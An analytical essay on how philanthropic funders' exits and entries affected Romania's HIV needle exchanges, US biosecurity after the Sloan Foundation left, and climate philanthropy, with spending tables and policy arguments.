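Romania was willing to spend money on HIV. In the late 1980s thousands of children, many of them in hospitals and orphanages, caught the virus through medical care. Their parents and supporters campaigned for treatment, and the government introduced universal access to it in 2001. In 2015 the government spent about €70 million on treatment and about €500,000 on prevention, according to UNAIDS's *Country Progress Report on AIDS* (2016). Most of the prevention work involved testing pregnant women and the general public, and providing services for people who inject drugs.

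Needle exchange had no comparable group of supporters. Open Society Foundations says the government neglected services that were controversial because they sent money to charities and helped unpopular people. A 2008 government programme had set aside money for such services, but Botescu and colleagues report that the law did not allow the state to grant it to charities. The national anti-drug agency was also temporarily dissolved, and the country had four health ministers in two years.

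Cost does not explain the decision well. Valentin Simionov of the Romanian Harm Reduction Network told IPS (*New HIV Epidemic Looms over Romania*) that fully supporting exchanges for 9,000 people would cost €4 million a year. Treating one person with HIV cost about €6,000 a year, or €120,000 over twenty years, so the exchanges would pay for themselves if they prevented about 33 infections a year. Simionov was campaigning for the service, but the government's own spending on treatment came to slightly more than €6,000 per patient. But the savings would have come years later, and the money for syringes had to come from a budget already under pressure from the financial crisis.

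### What it took to restart

ARAS kept its exchange open by winning EU money for projects that helped drug users find work. It had to organise job training and collect a copy of each client's identity card, which was difficult because many people who inject drugs have no papers. Daniel Wolfe, who ran Open Society's international harm reduction programme, told IPS that EU social funds did not cover sterile syringes. Yet Botescu and colleagues say ARAS bought about 900,000 syringes for 2012 with an EU-financed grant. The rules may have differed between grants.

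Government support returned slowly. In the first half of 2012 the anti-drug agency supplied 145,000 syringes and helped a new charity, Carusel, open a centre that served 40 people a day, two days a week. The health ministry paid for another 200,000 syringes in 2013, but participants at the roundtable that year said the government also needed to pay for staff and distribution. ARAS later got money from the city of Bucharest for three years, and from Norway and the French AIDS charity Sidaction.

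The Global Fund also resumed funding needle exchange indirectly. Its rule about EU members did not apply to tuberculosis, so from 2015 a €960,000 grant for tuberculosis and HIV prevention helped pay for the service. This time, according to Oberth, the Global Fund required Romania to plan, before the grant began, for the end of its tuberculosis funding.

Restarting was expensive because the outbreak had increased the need. The European agencies said Bucharest needed at least 1.8 million syringes a year in normal times and should consider 3.6 million during the outbreak. The higher figure was more than twice what the exchanges had handed out before the funders left, and in 2013 they still expected to distribute only about 900,000. Injectors' share of new HIV diagnoses eventually fell from 32.2% in 2013 to 11% in 2019, according to *HIV, HCV and HIV-HCV Coinfections in the General Population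 versus Inmates*. But *Beyond the Numbers* (Molnar, Jeziroska and colleagues, 2023) still describes Romania's services as precarious and limited to major cities, and puts HIV prevalence among people who inject drugs at 20%.

### Open Society's case against aiming for exit

Open Society eventually resumed work on harm reduction in Romania, but in a different role. It joined a campaign in several countries to make the Global Fund plan its departures and guarantee a basic level of service until governments took over.

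Its essay concludes that funders should change their priorities as a field changes instead of treating exit as the goal. When a government or large donor takes over a service, the first funder may need to pay for advocacy to protect it, or test something the government considers too risky. The essay's example is Pro ACT, a Romanian charity that houses people with intellectual disabilities. The state pays Pro ACT for each client, but the charity still needs private money to campaign for disability rights and try out services for people with the greatest needs.

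One objection is that a government has little reason to pay for a service while foreigners will. Dascalu, whose charity would benefit from new grants, told the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association that HIV prevention in Romania was not the Global Fund's responsibility. She wanted any future grant to include advocacy to make the state pay. Open Society also accepts that private funders should not stand in for governments forever.

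Romania's experience gives this objection only limited support. Withdrawal led the state to pay for some services, but very few. The 145,000 syringes that the anti-drug agency supplied in 2012 equalled about 9% of what the exchanges had distributed in 2009, which suggests that foreign grants had displaced little public money. Government spending on HIV prevention later fell from about €500,000 in 2015 to about €250,000 in 2016, according to UNAIDS (2017). A funder's departure puts pressure on a government only if the government expects to suffer when the service closes, and few Romanian voters were likely to punish politicians for closing a needle exchange.

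One weakness of Open Society's advice is that it gives no criterion for when to stop. A funder can always find another gap to fill, and staff who know a field well have reason to keep looking. The advice also fails if a funder replaces the service with advocacy before anyone else is ready to pay for it, because a campaign cannot supply clean syringes. It is most convincing where a funder can identify a particular obstacle and has a realistic chance of removing it. In Romania, one such obstacle was the law that kept public money from charities, and funders could have worked to change it while the Global Fund was still paying for the syringes.

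## Biosecurity before and after the Sloan Foundation's exit

Biosecurity is the effort to protect people from dangerous germs, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or come from an attacker. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, stopped funding the field in 2010, when the US government was spending more than $5 billion a year on it. Romania's needle exchanges, by contrast, lost their foreign funders before the Romanian government had agreed to pay for them.

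### What Sloan paid for

Before 2001, biosecurity hardly existed as a field outside government. Tom Inglesby, who ran a research centre that Sloan funded, explained why in GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013). Security funders saw biological attacks as a health problem, while health funders saw them as a security problem. The subject was also close to taboo, because people hoped that if nobody talked about such attacks, nobody would try one. Neither reason had much to do with the work's usefulness, so a funder willing to enter the field could expect to find good projects that lacked funding.

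The Sloan Foundation says it began funding biosecurity in 2000 and spent $44.1 million over ten years. It was already funding the field when someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, the Sloan programme director, said that staff studied the field, vetted possible grantees and invited proposals from a small number of people and organisations. One of the main grantees was Inglesby's centre, then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

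Sloan spent much of the money on preparing for an attack. It helped develop Ready.gov, the federal campaign that tells households how to prepare for emergencies. A 2001 grant paid lawyers at Georgetown University, who drafted a model law on states' emergency health powers. Within about four years, 33 states had adopted at least part of it. Interpol, the international police organisation, used a Sloan grant to hold its first global conference on bioterrorism, which drew more than 500 officials from 155 countries. Interpol received another $1.7 million in 2005 to train police.

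Other grants dealt with the dangers of biological research itself. Sloan paid for the Fink report, a National Academies study that considered which experiments might be too dangerous and called for a culture of responsibility among scientists. The foundation also funded work to stop companies from unknowingly selling the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail order. After two researchers held seminars with British life scientists and found that very few had ever considered how others might misuse their work, Sloan paid for the researchers to repeat the seminars in three more countries.

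### Why Sloan stopped

Olsiewski told GiveWell that Sloan typically funds an area for about ten years, apart from a few long-running programmes. In 2010 it also ended its Census of Marine Life and a project, begun in 2002, to identify species by their DNA. The biosecurity programme would therefore probably have ended at about the same time even if the government had never entered the field, although public spending made the exit easier to defend.

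Sloan didn't leave every part of the field either. It expanded its work on indoor microbes and started a programme in synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. Part of that programme covered *dual-use* research, which people could use for good or harm. Inglesby's centre still had a Sloan grant in 2013 for a project on governing synthetic biology. By the definitions used earlier, Sloan gave up most of its biosecurity niches and kept a small presence in one through its synthetic biology programme.

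### Whether Sloan brought in the government's money

Sloan credits its programme with drawing so much attention to biological threats that US biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010, to more than 21 times its old level. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put civilian biodefence spending at $5.65 billion in fiscal 2010, so the claim holds only if spending in 2000 was below about $270 million.

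That is possible. An analyst at Sloan's main grantee estimated civilian spending at $414 million in fiscal 2001, and *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes preparedness spending that was already rising before the large increase that followed the attacks. But the percentage depends heavily on the starting year and on what counts as biodefence. The table also includes figures from *HHS Biodefense Funding*, a government chart of the health department's spending, and from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), which covers military programmes as well.

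| Spending counted | Start | End | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian biodefence, 2001 to 2010 | $0.41 billion | $5.65 billion | 1,270% |
| Civilian biodefence, 2001 to 2009 | $0.41 billion | $8.18 billion | 1,870% |
| Health department only, 2001 to 2010 | $0.29 billion | $4.07 billion | 1,280% |
| Civilian and military, 2001 to 2008 (proposed) | $1.33 billion | $6.77 billion | 410% |

The 2009 figure is so high because it includes $2.2 billion that the government meant to spend over five years through Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks.

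The timing is evidence against Sloan being the main cause of the increase in spending. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, spending rose from $1.33 billion in fiscal 2001 to $4.97 billion in fiscal 2002, which began in October 2001 as the anthrax letters were arriving. That jump makes up two thirds of the total increase to 2008. Sloan had by then been in the field for little more than a year. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) dates the start of the investment under Presidents Bush and Obama to the attacks of 2001.

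Sloan has a better claim to have improved how the government used its money and powers. Olsiewski told GiveWell that Sloan's work was part of the reason the government issued guidance on sales of dangerous DNA, and that it helped get the FBI involved with synthetic biology. The federal government spent about $55 billion on civilian biodefence from fiscal 2001 to 2010, or roughly $1,250 for each dollar Sloan spent. If Sloan made that spending 0.1% more effective, the gain was worth more than the programme cost. Nobody has measured whether it did. Most accounts of Sloan's influence come from the foundation or people it funded, including a book about the programme by Gigi Gronvall, who worked at its main grantee.

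By 2005 more than 750 researchers had signed an open letter complaining that the new money for biodefence was drawing scientists away from other microbiology. Between the five years to 2000 and the period since, the number of federal grants for research on the germs most feared as weapons had risen from 33 to 497, while the number for research on harmless microbes that scientists use as models had fallen from 490 to 289. A foundation that takes credit for a rise in public spending also has to take some responsibility for the research that spending displaced.

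### What happened to the grantees

Sloan was still funding large meetings near the end of its biosecurity work. In October 2009 it funded a conference in Washington where more than 150 officials, scientists and analysts discussed how to counter biological weapons (Gronvall, Bouri et al., 2009, *Prevention of Biothreats*). Four years later, according to Olsiewski, many of Sloan's grantees were still working on biosecurity. She added that the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had also left the field, though she no longer followed it closely enough to be sure of every funder.

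Judging by its accounts, Inglesby's centre survived comfortably. It had 28 staff in 2013 and had spent about $6 million a year for several years. Its money came mainly from its host hospital system, three federal agencies, the Gates Foundation and Sloan's synthetic biology programme. A funder looking only at the centre's total budget would have concluded that Sloan's exit did no harm.

But agencies had mostly asked outside groups for work that the government needed. Inglesby said that without foundation money, researchers were losing the ability to choose their own questions, including ones that might have informed government policy, and that many people had left the field after funding fell. He was speaking to a possible new funder, so he had reason to stress the gap. Some independent work continued, since Sell and Watson at his centre were publishing a yearly count of federal spending that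 officials might not always have liked.

Sell and Watson's figures also contradict Inglesby's statement to GiveWell that the budgets of federal agencies working on biosecurity were about half what they had been five years earlier. They put civilian biodefence at $5.46 billion in fiscal 2008 and estimated $5.86 billion for 2013, a slight rise before inflation. Even the drop from the unusual peak of 2009 was only 28%, and BioShield's advance payment explains almost all of it. Inglesby may have had particular programmes in mind. The budget proposed for 2014 would have left preparedness grants for state and local health agencies 30% below their 2002 level, and those for hospitals 46% below their 2006 level. Public funding as a whole continued after Sloan left, but some of the work it supported shrank.

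### An empty niche in a rich field

Most of the biodefence budget was for something broader than biodefence. Programmes with no other purpose received $435 million in fiscal 2010, about 8% of the total. Sell and Watson's list shows where it went:

| Programmes solely for biodefence, fiscal 2010 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work with foreign laboratories and former weapons scientists | $169 million |
| Research on countermeasures at the Department of Homeland Security | $125 million |
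| BioWatch, which tests for germs released in an attack | $88 million |
| Military research on defence against biological weapons | $41 million |
| A trial of delivering medicines by post | $10 million |
| The State Department's office for biological weapons | $1.8 million |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that efforts to prevent anyone from developing or using biological weapons had received less than 2% of all federal bioweapons money since 2001. That was still close to $1 billion, about twenty times Sloan's budget, and the center later reported that prevention funding had more than doubled between fiscal 2007 and 2009.

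Independent scrutiny of dangerous research was much scarcer. In September 2011, after Sloan's programme had ended, the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his Dutch laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could infect ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work. A federal advisory board first voted against publishing the experiments, but they later appeared in print. The government had paid for the research and also had to judge whether it was too dangerous to share, and spending another billion dollars on vaccines would have done little to provide an independent judgement.

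### Why Open Philanthropy entered

GiveWell's staff, including Alexander Berger, interviewed Olsiewski and Inglesby in 2013 while looking for causes for what became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The resulting *Biosecurity* (2014) was a quick survey based mainly on conversations with four experts. It found that the federal government had spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012 and that philanthropic funding was very limited. The only foundation GiveWell knew of with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, appeared to have spent about $1.5 million on it in 2011.

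Because the government already spent so much, GiveWell suspected that advocacy might offer the highest returns. It also expected the danger to grow as biotechnology became cheaper and easier to use, and thought an engineered germ could in principle be far worse than anything nature had produced. Later that year, GiveWell staff asked Gronvall how foundations could help shape policy on dual-use research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Gigi Gronvall, Senior Associate, University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC)* (2014).

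Open Philanthropy started funding the field around 2015, and some of its grants closely followed this reasoning. It reports that it supported a panel of former officials, now the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in 2018, and then gave the panel another $2.97 million to press for better US policy. By February 2024 Open Philanthropy had given $191 million for biosecurity, more than four times what Sloan spent in a decade. It also began funding Inglesby's centre.

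### How much philanthropy the field receives

In early 2024, a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy spent about 40 hours estimating how much foundations worldwide spend on biosecurity. The researcher spent most of that time searching the web for funders, using terms such as "bioweapons" and "disease surveillance", and then reading their reports to set a low and a high figure for each. The low figures totaled $780 million and the high figures $1.6 billion. As a check, the researcher estimated all public health philanthropy and assumed that biosecurity received 1% of it, which gave about $1.3 billion.

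The final guess was around $1 billion a year, with 70% confidence that the true figure was between $500 million and $2 billion. The range would be wider if it allowed for disagreement about what biosecurity includes. Four funders dominate the total: the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the vaccine coalition CEPI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

The researcher estimated spending by purpose by assuming that each funder split its money equally among its stated interests. By this estimate, about 4% went to preventing the worst cases, such as engineered pandemics that could threaten civilisation. A reader then noticed that the calculation gave too much weight to funders with many interests. The corrected figures are below.

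| Purpose | Yearly philanthropy |
|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | $309 million |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million |
| Research on how germs cause disease | $197 million |
| Treatments | $142 million |
| Drug-resistant infections | $114 million |
| Worst-case risks | $38 million |
| Everything else | $31 million |

The correction barely changed the share for worst-case risks, but it made one of the researcher's own checks look worse, because an independent source put philanthropy for drug-resistant infections at $200 million to $230 million, about twice the corrected estimate. Another reader found that the researcher had mistaken a five-year US budget request of $88.2 billion for one year's spending. Actual spending was closer to $24 billion in 2023. This change cut the US share of the researcher's estimate of worldwide government biosecurity spending from about 90% to 25%, and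 that estimate was itself probably too high.

The 4% is best read as money given explicitly for the worst cases. A vaccine that companies can adapt quickly to a new virus would also help in an engineered pandemic, even if its funder didn't have one in mind. Still, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, far more money goes to natural outbreaks than to deliberate or engineered ones. The researcher also thought that more than 80% of philanthropic money for the worst cases came from funders connected with effective altruism, mainly Open Philanthropy.

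That funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026, up from the $30 million a year that the researcher attributed to it. If other funders' spending has stayed the same, money for the worst cases has roughly tripled in about two years. Assuming logarithmic returns, the next dollar there would then do about a third as much good as before. Coefficient would reply that the problem has grown too, because AI could help attackers design weapons. It also worries about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Immune systems might not recognise these bacteria.

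### Pandemic money since COVID-19

Governments tend to pay for biosecurity after a disaster and lose interest when nothing further happens. Olsiewski and Inglesby described this pattern in 2013, twelve years after the anthrax letters. BioShield followed it fairly closely. Congress had set aside $5.6 billion for ten years to guarantee drug companies a buyer. Kadlec writes in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that by the time the fund neared expiry, the government had bought eight products and had 80 more in advanced development. In 2013 Congress renewed the programme and suggested $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year. The administration asked for $250 million for the first year.

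COVID-19 set off a much larger boom. The Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years, more than the government had spent on civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2013, though Congress does not always appropriate what an administration requests. Foundations also expanded their work.

Funding was falling by 2025. The American aid cuts that hit HIV programmes also threatened the laboratories and vaccination systems that detect and contain outbreaks in poorer countries. That year GiveWell noted forecasts that US aid for global health might fall by about half in fiscal 2026, less than the 90% it had first feared. In 2026 the head of Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines and manages emergency stockpiles, warned in *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that the funding model for such work was "collapsing" as donors moved money from aid to conventional defence. Her organisation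 depends on this aid and the essay gives no totals, so it is better evidence that funding was falling than of how much.

Domestic biodefence funding does not always rise and fall with aid, and more of it would not necessarily help against new threats. The Federation of American Scientists argued in June 2026 that the US system for governing biosecurity is structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of threat.

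Some private funders have returned to biosecurity. Carnegie, which Olsiewski had listed in 2013 among the funders that had left, gave $900,000 in 2026 for a three-year project to train African experts and officials in reducing biological threats, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center (2026). Grants of that size cannot replace much government aid, but they can pay for people who might persuade governments to act.

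### What funders back now

Funders who worry about the worst cases have mostly left vaccines to richer institutions and chosen defences that would work against any germ. One example is far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne germs without harming people. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of about $750,000 to the University of Pretoria to study far-UVC, and $900,000 in 2024 for Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on far-UVC, better protective masks and disinfecting air with vapour. Larger sums have gone to early warning, including $3.4 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, and to policy, including $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2025.

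Screening DNA orders is also popular. Companies that sell DNA seem to pay for much of it, while philanthropists probably spend between $1 million and $10 million a year on it, by the 2024 researcher's rough guess. SecureDNA, which develops screening tools, named Open Philanthropy as its only philanthropic collaborator.

In the 2000s, the Sloan Foundation worked on screening DNA orders and on cleaning the air in large buildings. In 2005 it paid the main American society of heating and ventilation engineers to teach building managers about air filtration. More than a decade later, a new funder still found work to do in both areas, which suggests that the government never met the need in either. It could also mean that the work is hard to finish, because air filters cost building owners money and buyers can avoid screening by ordering DNA from the least careful seller.

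### Whether Sloan left at the right time

The case for leaving in 2010 is strong for most of what Sloan funded. A household preparedness campaign belongs in a government department, and once Ready.gov existed, a foundation had little reason to keep paying for one. The same is true of hospital planning and stockpiles, where Sloan's average of $4.4 million a year would have added little to the billions being spent. Sloan's main grantee kept a stable budget, and federal spending held up for at least three more years. Leaving also freed Sloan's money to start something else, which is the purpose of a ten-year cycle.

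Critics of Sloan's exit can point to the years before Open Philanthropy arrived around 2015. Carnegie and MacArthur had also left by 2013, so researchers who wanted to question official policy had few funders to apply to. During that period, the bird flu experiments caused a public dispute over the same kind of risk that the Fink report had examined. Olsiewski, who had worked in the field, did not think a bioterrorist attack had become less likely since 2001.

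The gap was less damaging than it sounds. Sloan had spent a decade funding work on the risks of dangerous research without preventing those experiments, so a few more years of grants might not have changed the outcome. It also kept funding work on dual-use research through its synthetic biology grants. Unlike the funder's exit in Bucharest, Sloan's led to no known disaster, and a foundation of its size could not have prepared the world for COVID-19.

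Sloan was probably right to stop funding preparedness, but it left independent policy research too early. At $1 million a year, a smaller programme for that research would have used little more than 1% of the roughly $75 million Sloan was giving away annually across all its causes. By 2015 it would have cost $5 million, about a ninth of what Sloan had already spent on biosecurity. The fixed ten-year cycle was flawed because it ended the work nobody else would fund at the same time as the work the government had taken over.

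## Climate philanthropy in a crowded field

Climate philanthropy kept growing after governments and companies entered the field. Foundations gave about $1.7 billion for mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) in 2019, $4.8 billion in 2023 (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, *Funding trends 2024*, 2024), and $6 billion in 2024. Meanwhile, the US government introduced the largest climate subsidies in its history and cut many of them within three years.

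### Giving compared with investment

Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion for climate mitigation in 2024, according to *Funding trends 2026* (2026) by ClimateWorks, a foundation that makes climate grants and tracks those of others. The range is wide because gifts from individuals are hard to trace. The total was about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide, the first time the share had passed 2%. Foundations supplied between a third and a half of the total, and most of what is known about where climate giving goes comes from their grants.

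*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts public and private climate finance at just over $2 trillion in 2024, about twice the 2020 figure. Foundation grants for mitigation equalled about 0.3% of the 2024 total, so another dollar from a foundation might seem to make almost no difference.

But the two sums mostly pay for different things. Households supplied $333 billion of the investment by buying products such as electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Banks and other commercial lenders and investors supplied $572 billion. Very little of this money reaches the charities that foundations support. In a ClimateWorks survey of American nonprofits, philanthropy paid for 88% of their climate spending, governments for 7% and fees for 5%. A group that campaigns for cleaner steel would still need donors if households bought twice as many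 electric cars.

A funder's estimate of marginal value also depends on which measure of total funding it uses. If returns are logarithmic, the growth in foundation grants since 2020 would have cut the value of the next dollar by about 60%, and the growth in all climate finance would have cut it by half. Both estimates assume that the opportunities stayed the same, but the cost of solar power fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93%. Cheaper technology makes some grants more valuable, such as those that fund advice to a government that is rewriting its electricity rules, and makes others unnecessary, such as those that fund an ordinary solar farm.

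### Where foundations give

The table shows foundations' average yearly grants from 2019 to 2023 for some kinds of work, using figures from Esmaeili and colleagues. Public engagement means campaigns and other efforts to build public support. The table omits grants for work in several regions at once, which made up 29% of the money.

| | US | Europe | China | India | Africa | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
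| Public engagement | $205m | $55m | $5m | $4m | $5m | $7m |
| Clean electricity | $135m | $30m | $12m | $45m | $40m | $9m |
| Transport | $60m | $28m | $12m | $10m | $1.5m | $1.4m |
| Buildings | $45m | $35m | $3m | $10m | $2m | $1.2m |
| Forests | $28m | $17m | $0.8m | $1.3m | $22m | $105m |
| Industry | $20m | $18m | $11m | $3m | $2.1m | $0.2m |

New funding has mostly gone to the same sectors as before. Grants for cutting industrial emissions almost tripled between 2019 and 2023, from $45 million to $130 million. Foundation grants overall also almost tripled, so industry's share stayed at 2% to 3%, although industry produces more than a third of the world's emissions. Investors have also favored other sectors, with energy, transport and buildings receiving nearly 95% of all mitigation finance in 2024.

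The share of grants meant for a single country or region that went to the United States and Europe rose from just over 60% between 2019 and 2023 to more than 70% in 2024, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). Even money meant for poorer countries often goes through Western organisations. About 45% of grants from 2019 to 2023 were for work in the US and Europe, but grantees based there received at least 75% of the money.

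Low funding for a niche in the table doesn't prove that it is a good place to give. Surabi Menon of ClimateWorks says that foundations give little in Africa, Asia and Latin America partly because their boards restrict where they can give, their staff struggle to vet unfamiliar groups and cross-border grants are expensive to administer. These reasons have little to do with how much good the money could do. She also mentions a shortage of grantees and doubts about how much money they could use, which would limit any new funder too. Grantees in at least one niche could take much more. Foundation grants for food and agriculture in Africa rose from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024, though the totals don't measure how well the grantees used the extra money.

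A funder might also have good reasons to give in rich countries, because policies there can make technology cheaper everywhere, as Germany's solar subsidies did. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, estimated that the US and Europe would produce less than a fifth of this century's emissions. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) argues that the effects of their climate policies abroad can easily be ten times as large as the effects at home. This supports grants for new technology or for policies that other countries might copy, but it is a weaker defence of the $45 million a year that foundations spent on American buildings.

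### Adaptation

*Adaptation* means preparing for the effects of climate change, for example by planting crops that survive drought. Hitt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Foundation funding for climate change adaptation and resilience 2025* that foundations gave $870 million for adaptation in 2024, 120% more than in 2021. The estimate covers 40 foundations, so the true total is probably higher. Public and private investment in adaptation was $64 billion, about 3% of all climate finance.

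Africa received about $900 million over the four years, more than any other region, according to AgFunderNews' *‘Philanthropy can’t do it alone’ says Gates Foundation*. Asia and Oceania have more than half of the world's people but received less than 10% of the money, and Latin America received less than 3%. Among types of work, foundations gave least to infrastructure and disaster preparation. Governments have to pay for most sea walls and storm drains, so low foundation spending on them is less worrying than low spending on, say, health in Latin America.

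Some of the growth may come from relabelling. The Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion between 2022 and 2025 to help small farmers adapt. The average of $350 million a year would be 40% of the 2024 total if all of it counted. Hitt and colleagues say this work grew out of the foundation's long-standing agricultural programme, which it has "reframed" around resilience. Relabelling had the opposite effect in HIV, where it removed some funders from the lists. But relabelling by one foundation can't explain the whole trend, because the number of foundations in the survey that made adaptation grants rose by 55%.

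In a conversation published by the Packard Foundation, ClimateWorks president Helen Mountford said climate funders used to worry that adaptation would take money from mitigation. She argued that adaptation brings in health, food and development funders who would not otherwise give to climate work. Foundation grants for mitigation rose from $3.4 billion to $6 billion while adaptation funding was also growing, though they might have risen faster without the competition.

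### Funders who stayed

Many large foundations expanded their climate work as the field became more crowded. In 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation committed $1 billion over five years. The Packard Foundation helped create a group of funders that has raised more than $1.2 billion to protect tropical forests and aims to raise $2 billion.

The size of the funding gap, which these funders often cite, is a poor argument for more philanthropy. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs to invest at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times what it invests now. Even at the highest estimate, all climate giving would cover less than half of one percent of the gap. The funders' better argument is that foundations can take risks and try things that governments and investors then copy. Whether that argument holds depends on what each grant does.

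### Funders who looked for gaps

In 2021 Founders Pledge concluded that the surge in climate giving had probably made the average grant less valuable, and that donors had to be more selective. It advised them to check whether another donor would soon make the same grant if they didn't, and whether the work itself would add anything, since a campaign that nobody else would fund may still be the "1001st voice" making the same argument.

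This led it to technologies that other climate funders disliked or ignored, such as advanced nuclear power, carbon capture and ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It also argued that damage rises faster than temperature, so donors should give extra weight to futures in which wind and solar power fall short, where these technologies would matter most.

Founders Pledge also changed what it funded as areas became crowded. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, it gave $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force and $400,000 to Carbon180, two groups that promote neglected technologies in Washington. It then judged that American policy work aimed at quick results was "increasingly saturated". Its next large grant to the Clean Air Task Force paid for expansion into countries such as China and India, where new coal plants could lock in decades of emissions.

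Giving Green, another charity that recommends climate groups, reached similar conclusions. Its 2025 strategy favoured policy for nuclear power, geothermal energy, cleaner industry and carbon removal (Giving Green, 2025). It estimates that its research moved $27.8 million to climate groups that year (Giving Green, 2026), while Founders Pledge's climate fund granted $38.8 million. Together, these sums equal about 1% of what foundations gave for mitigation in 2024. The two organisations could still crowd a small niche if both chose the same one.

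Both organisations assume that other donors neglect these technologies for bad reasons. Founders Pledge says that nuclear power conflicts with the ideology of much of the green movement. But some donors may avoid it because reactors have often cost too much and taken too long to build.

### Funders who stayed out

In a quick survey, *Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2013), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) identified research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, as the most promising part of climate philanthropy. Its reasons were that few philanthropists supported this research and that it could be crucial if warming turned out far worse than expected. In December 2021 it commissioned another review, described in Rethink Priorities' *Research in brief*, that compared climate philanthropy with public and private funding.

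*Climate Change*, by Longview, which advises large donors, says that climate as a whole is not neglected compared with Longview's other causes. It lists nuclear energy and carbon capture as possible exceptions, and Founders Pledge favours both.

These organisations agree about which parts of climate work lack money, but they make different decisions because they have different alternatives. Donors to Founders Pledge's climate fund have already chosen climate, so the fund only has to find the best niche within it. Coefficient Giving can also spend its money on malaria or pandemics, so it has to compare even the best climate niche with the best work in other causes.

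### Breakthrough Energy's exit from policy

Breakthrough Energy, a climate organisation founded by Bill Gates, cut dozens of staff in March 2025. It closed its American policy team and its European unit and dismissed most of the staff who worked with other climate groups. Gelles (2025) reported in The New York Times that Gates saw poor prospects for the policy team while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. A spokesperson told GeekWire that Gates remained committed to clean energy innovation.

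Gates was therefore leaving a niche because he thought the work could no longer succeed, not because other funders had made it unnecessary. Founders Pledge describes Breakthrough as the largest funder of energy innovation policy, so Breakthrough's grantees lost their main donor while facing hostile politics.

This loss did not show up in total climate giving. ClimateWorks sees early signs that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025, while Giving Green wrote in September of "significant losses" in both philanthropic and federal funding. Both can be right, because Giving Green works in the niche that Breakthrough left, and a field that receives $6 billion a year from foundations can easily keep growing while one niche loses its largest funder.

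Founders Pledge replaced some of the money. Within a month it gave $3.5 million to start the Innovation Initiative, which kept former Breakthrough staff working together on policy, and it later budgeted $600,000 to replace Breakthrough's grants to conservative groups. The work could resume quickly because the staff had not yet dispersed. The share of Breakthrough's funding that was replaced cannot be determined from these two grants. A fund that had already committed its money for the year could not have responded so quickly.

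### The rise and fall of American subsidies

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which passed without Republican votes, offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and subsidies for solar power, wind, batteries and other clean energy. In July 2025 a Republican Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which sharply cut support for renewables. According to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025), the new law kept tax credits for newer technologies and the Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office, which lends to energy projects too new for most banks.

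The second Trump administration did further damage without new laws by cutting staff at the Department of Energy and cancelling projects that Congress had already funded. During Trump's first term, Republican senators had protected energy research from proposed cuts, so many funders expected the second term to be less severe than it was. Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) admit in *Robust to Risk* that they made this mistake too.

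The effect on worldwide investment was smaller. Climate finance still grew about 2.5% in 2025, down from 6% the year before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the fall in spending on large solar farms and onshore wind mainly to China, where new electricity pricing rules made investors uncertain. Technologies that had become cheap were better able to withstand the loss of American support than those that still depended on it.

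A funder that had moved from advocacy to financing projects was more exposed. Breakthrough's Catalyst fund, which had raised more than $1 billion to help build the first plants using new technologies, had stopped making new investments by February 2026. Bloomberg's *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers* (2026) notes that changes in federal policy were squeezing the companies building such plants. Catalyst had also spent much of its money by then, so the subsidy cuts may not have been the main reason it stopped. Still, Breakthrough had closed its American policy team four months before Congress voted on the subsidies that such companies relied on.

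Most climate funders had not given up advocacy. Between 2019 and 2023, foundations spent an average of $205 million a year on public engagement in the United States and another $130 million on governance, diplomacy and legal work. Founders Pledge faults how they spent this money. In *All In* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it estimated that climate groups on the political right received about $30 million, compared with more than $300 million for those on the left. When power changed hands, few climate groups had much influence with the party that controlled Congress.

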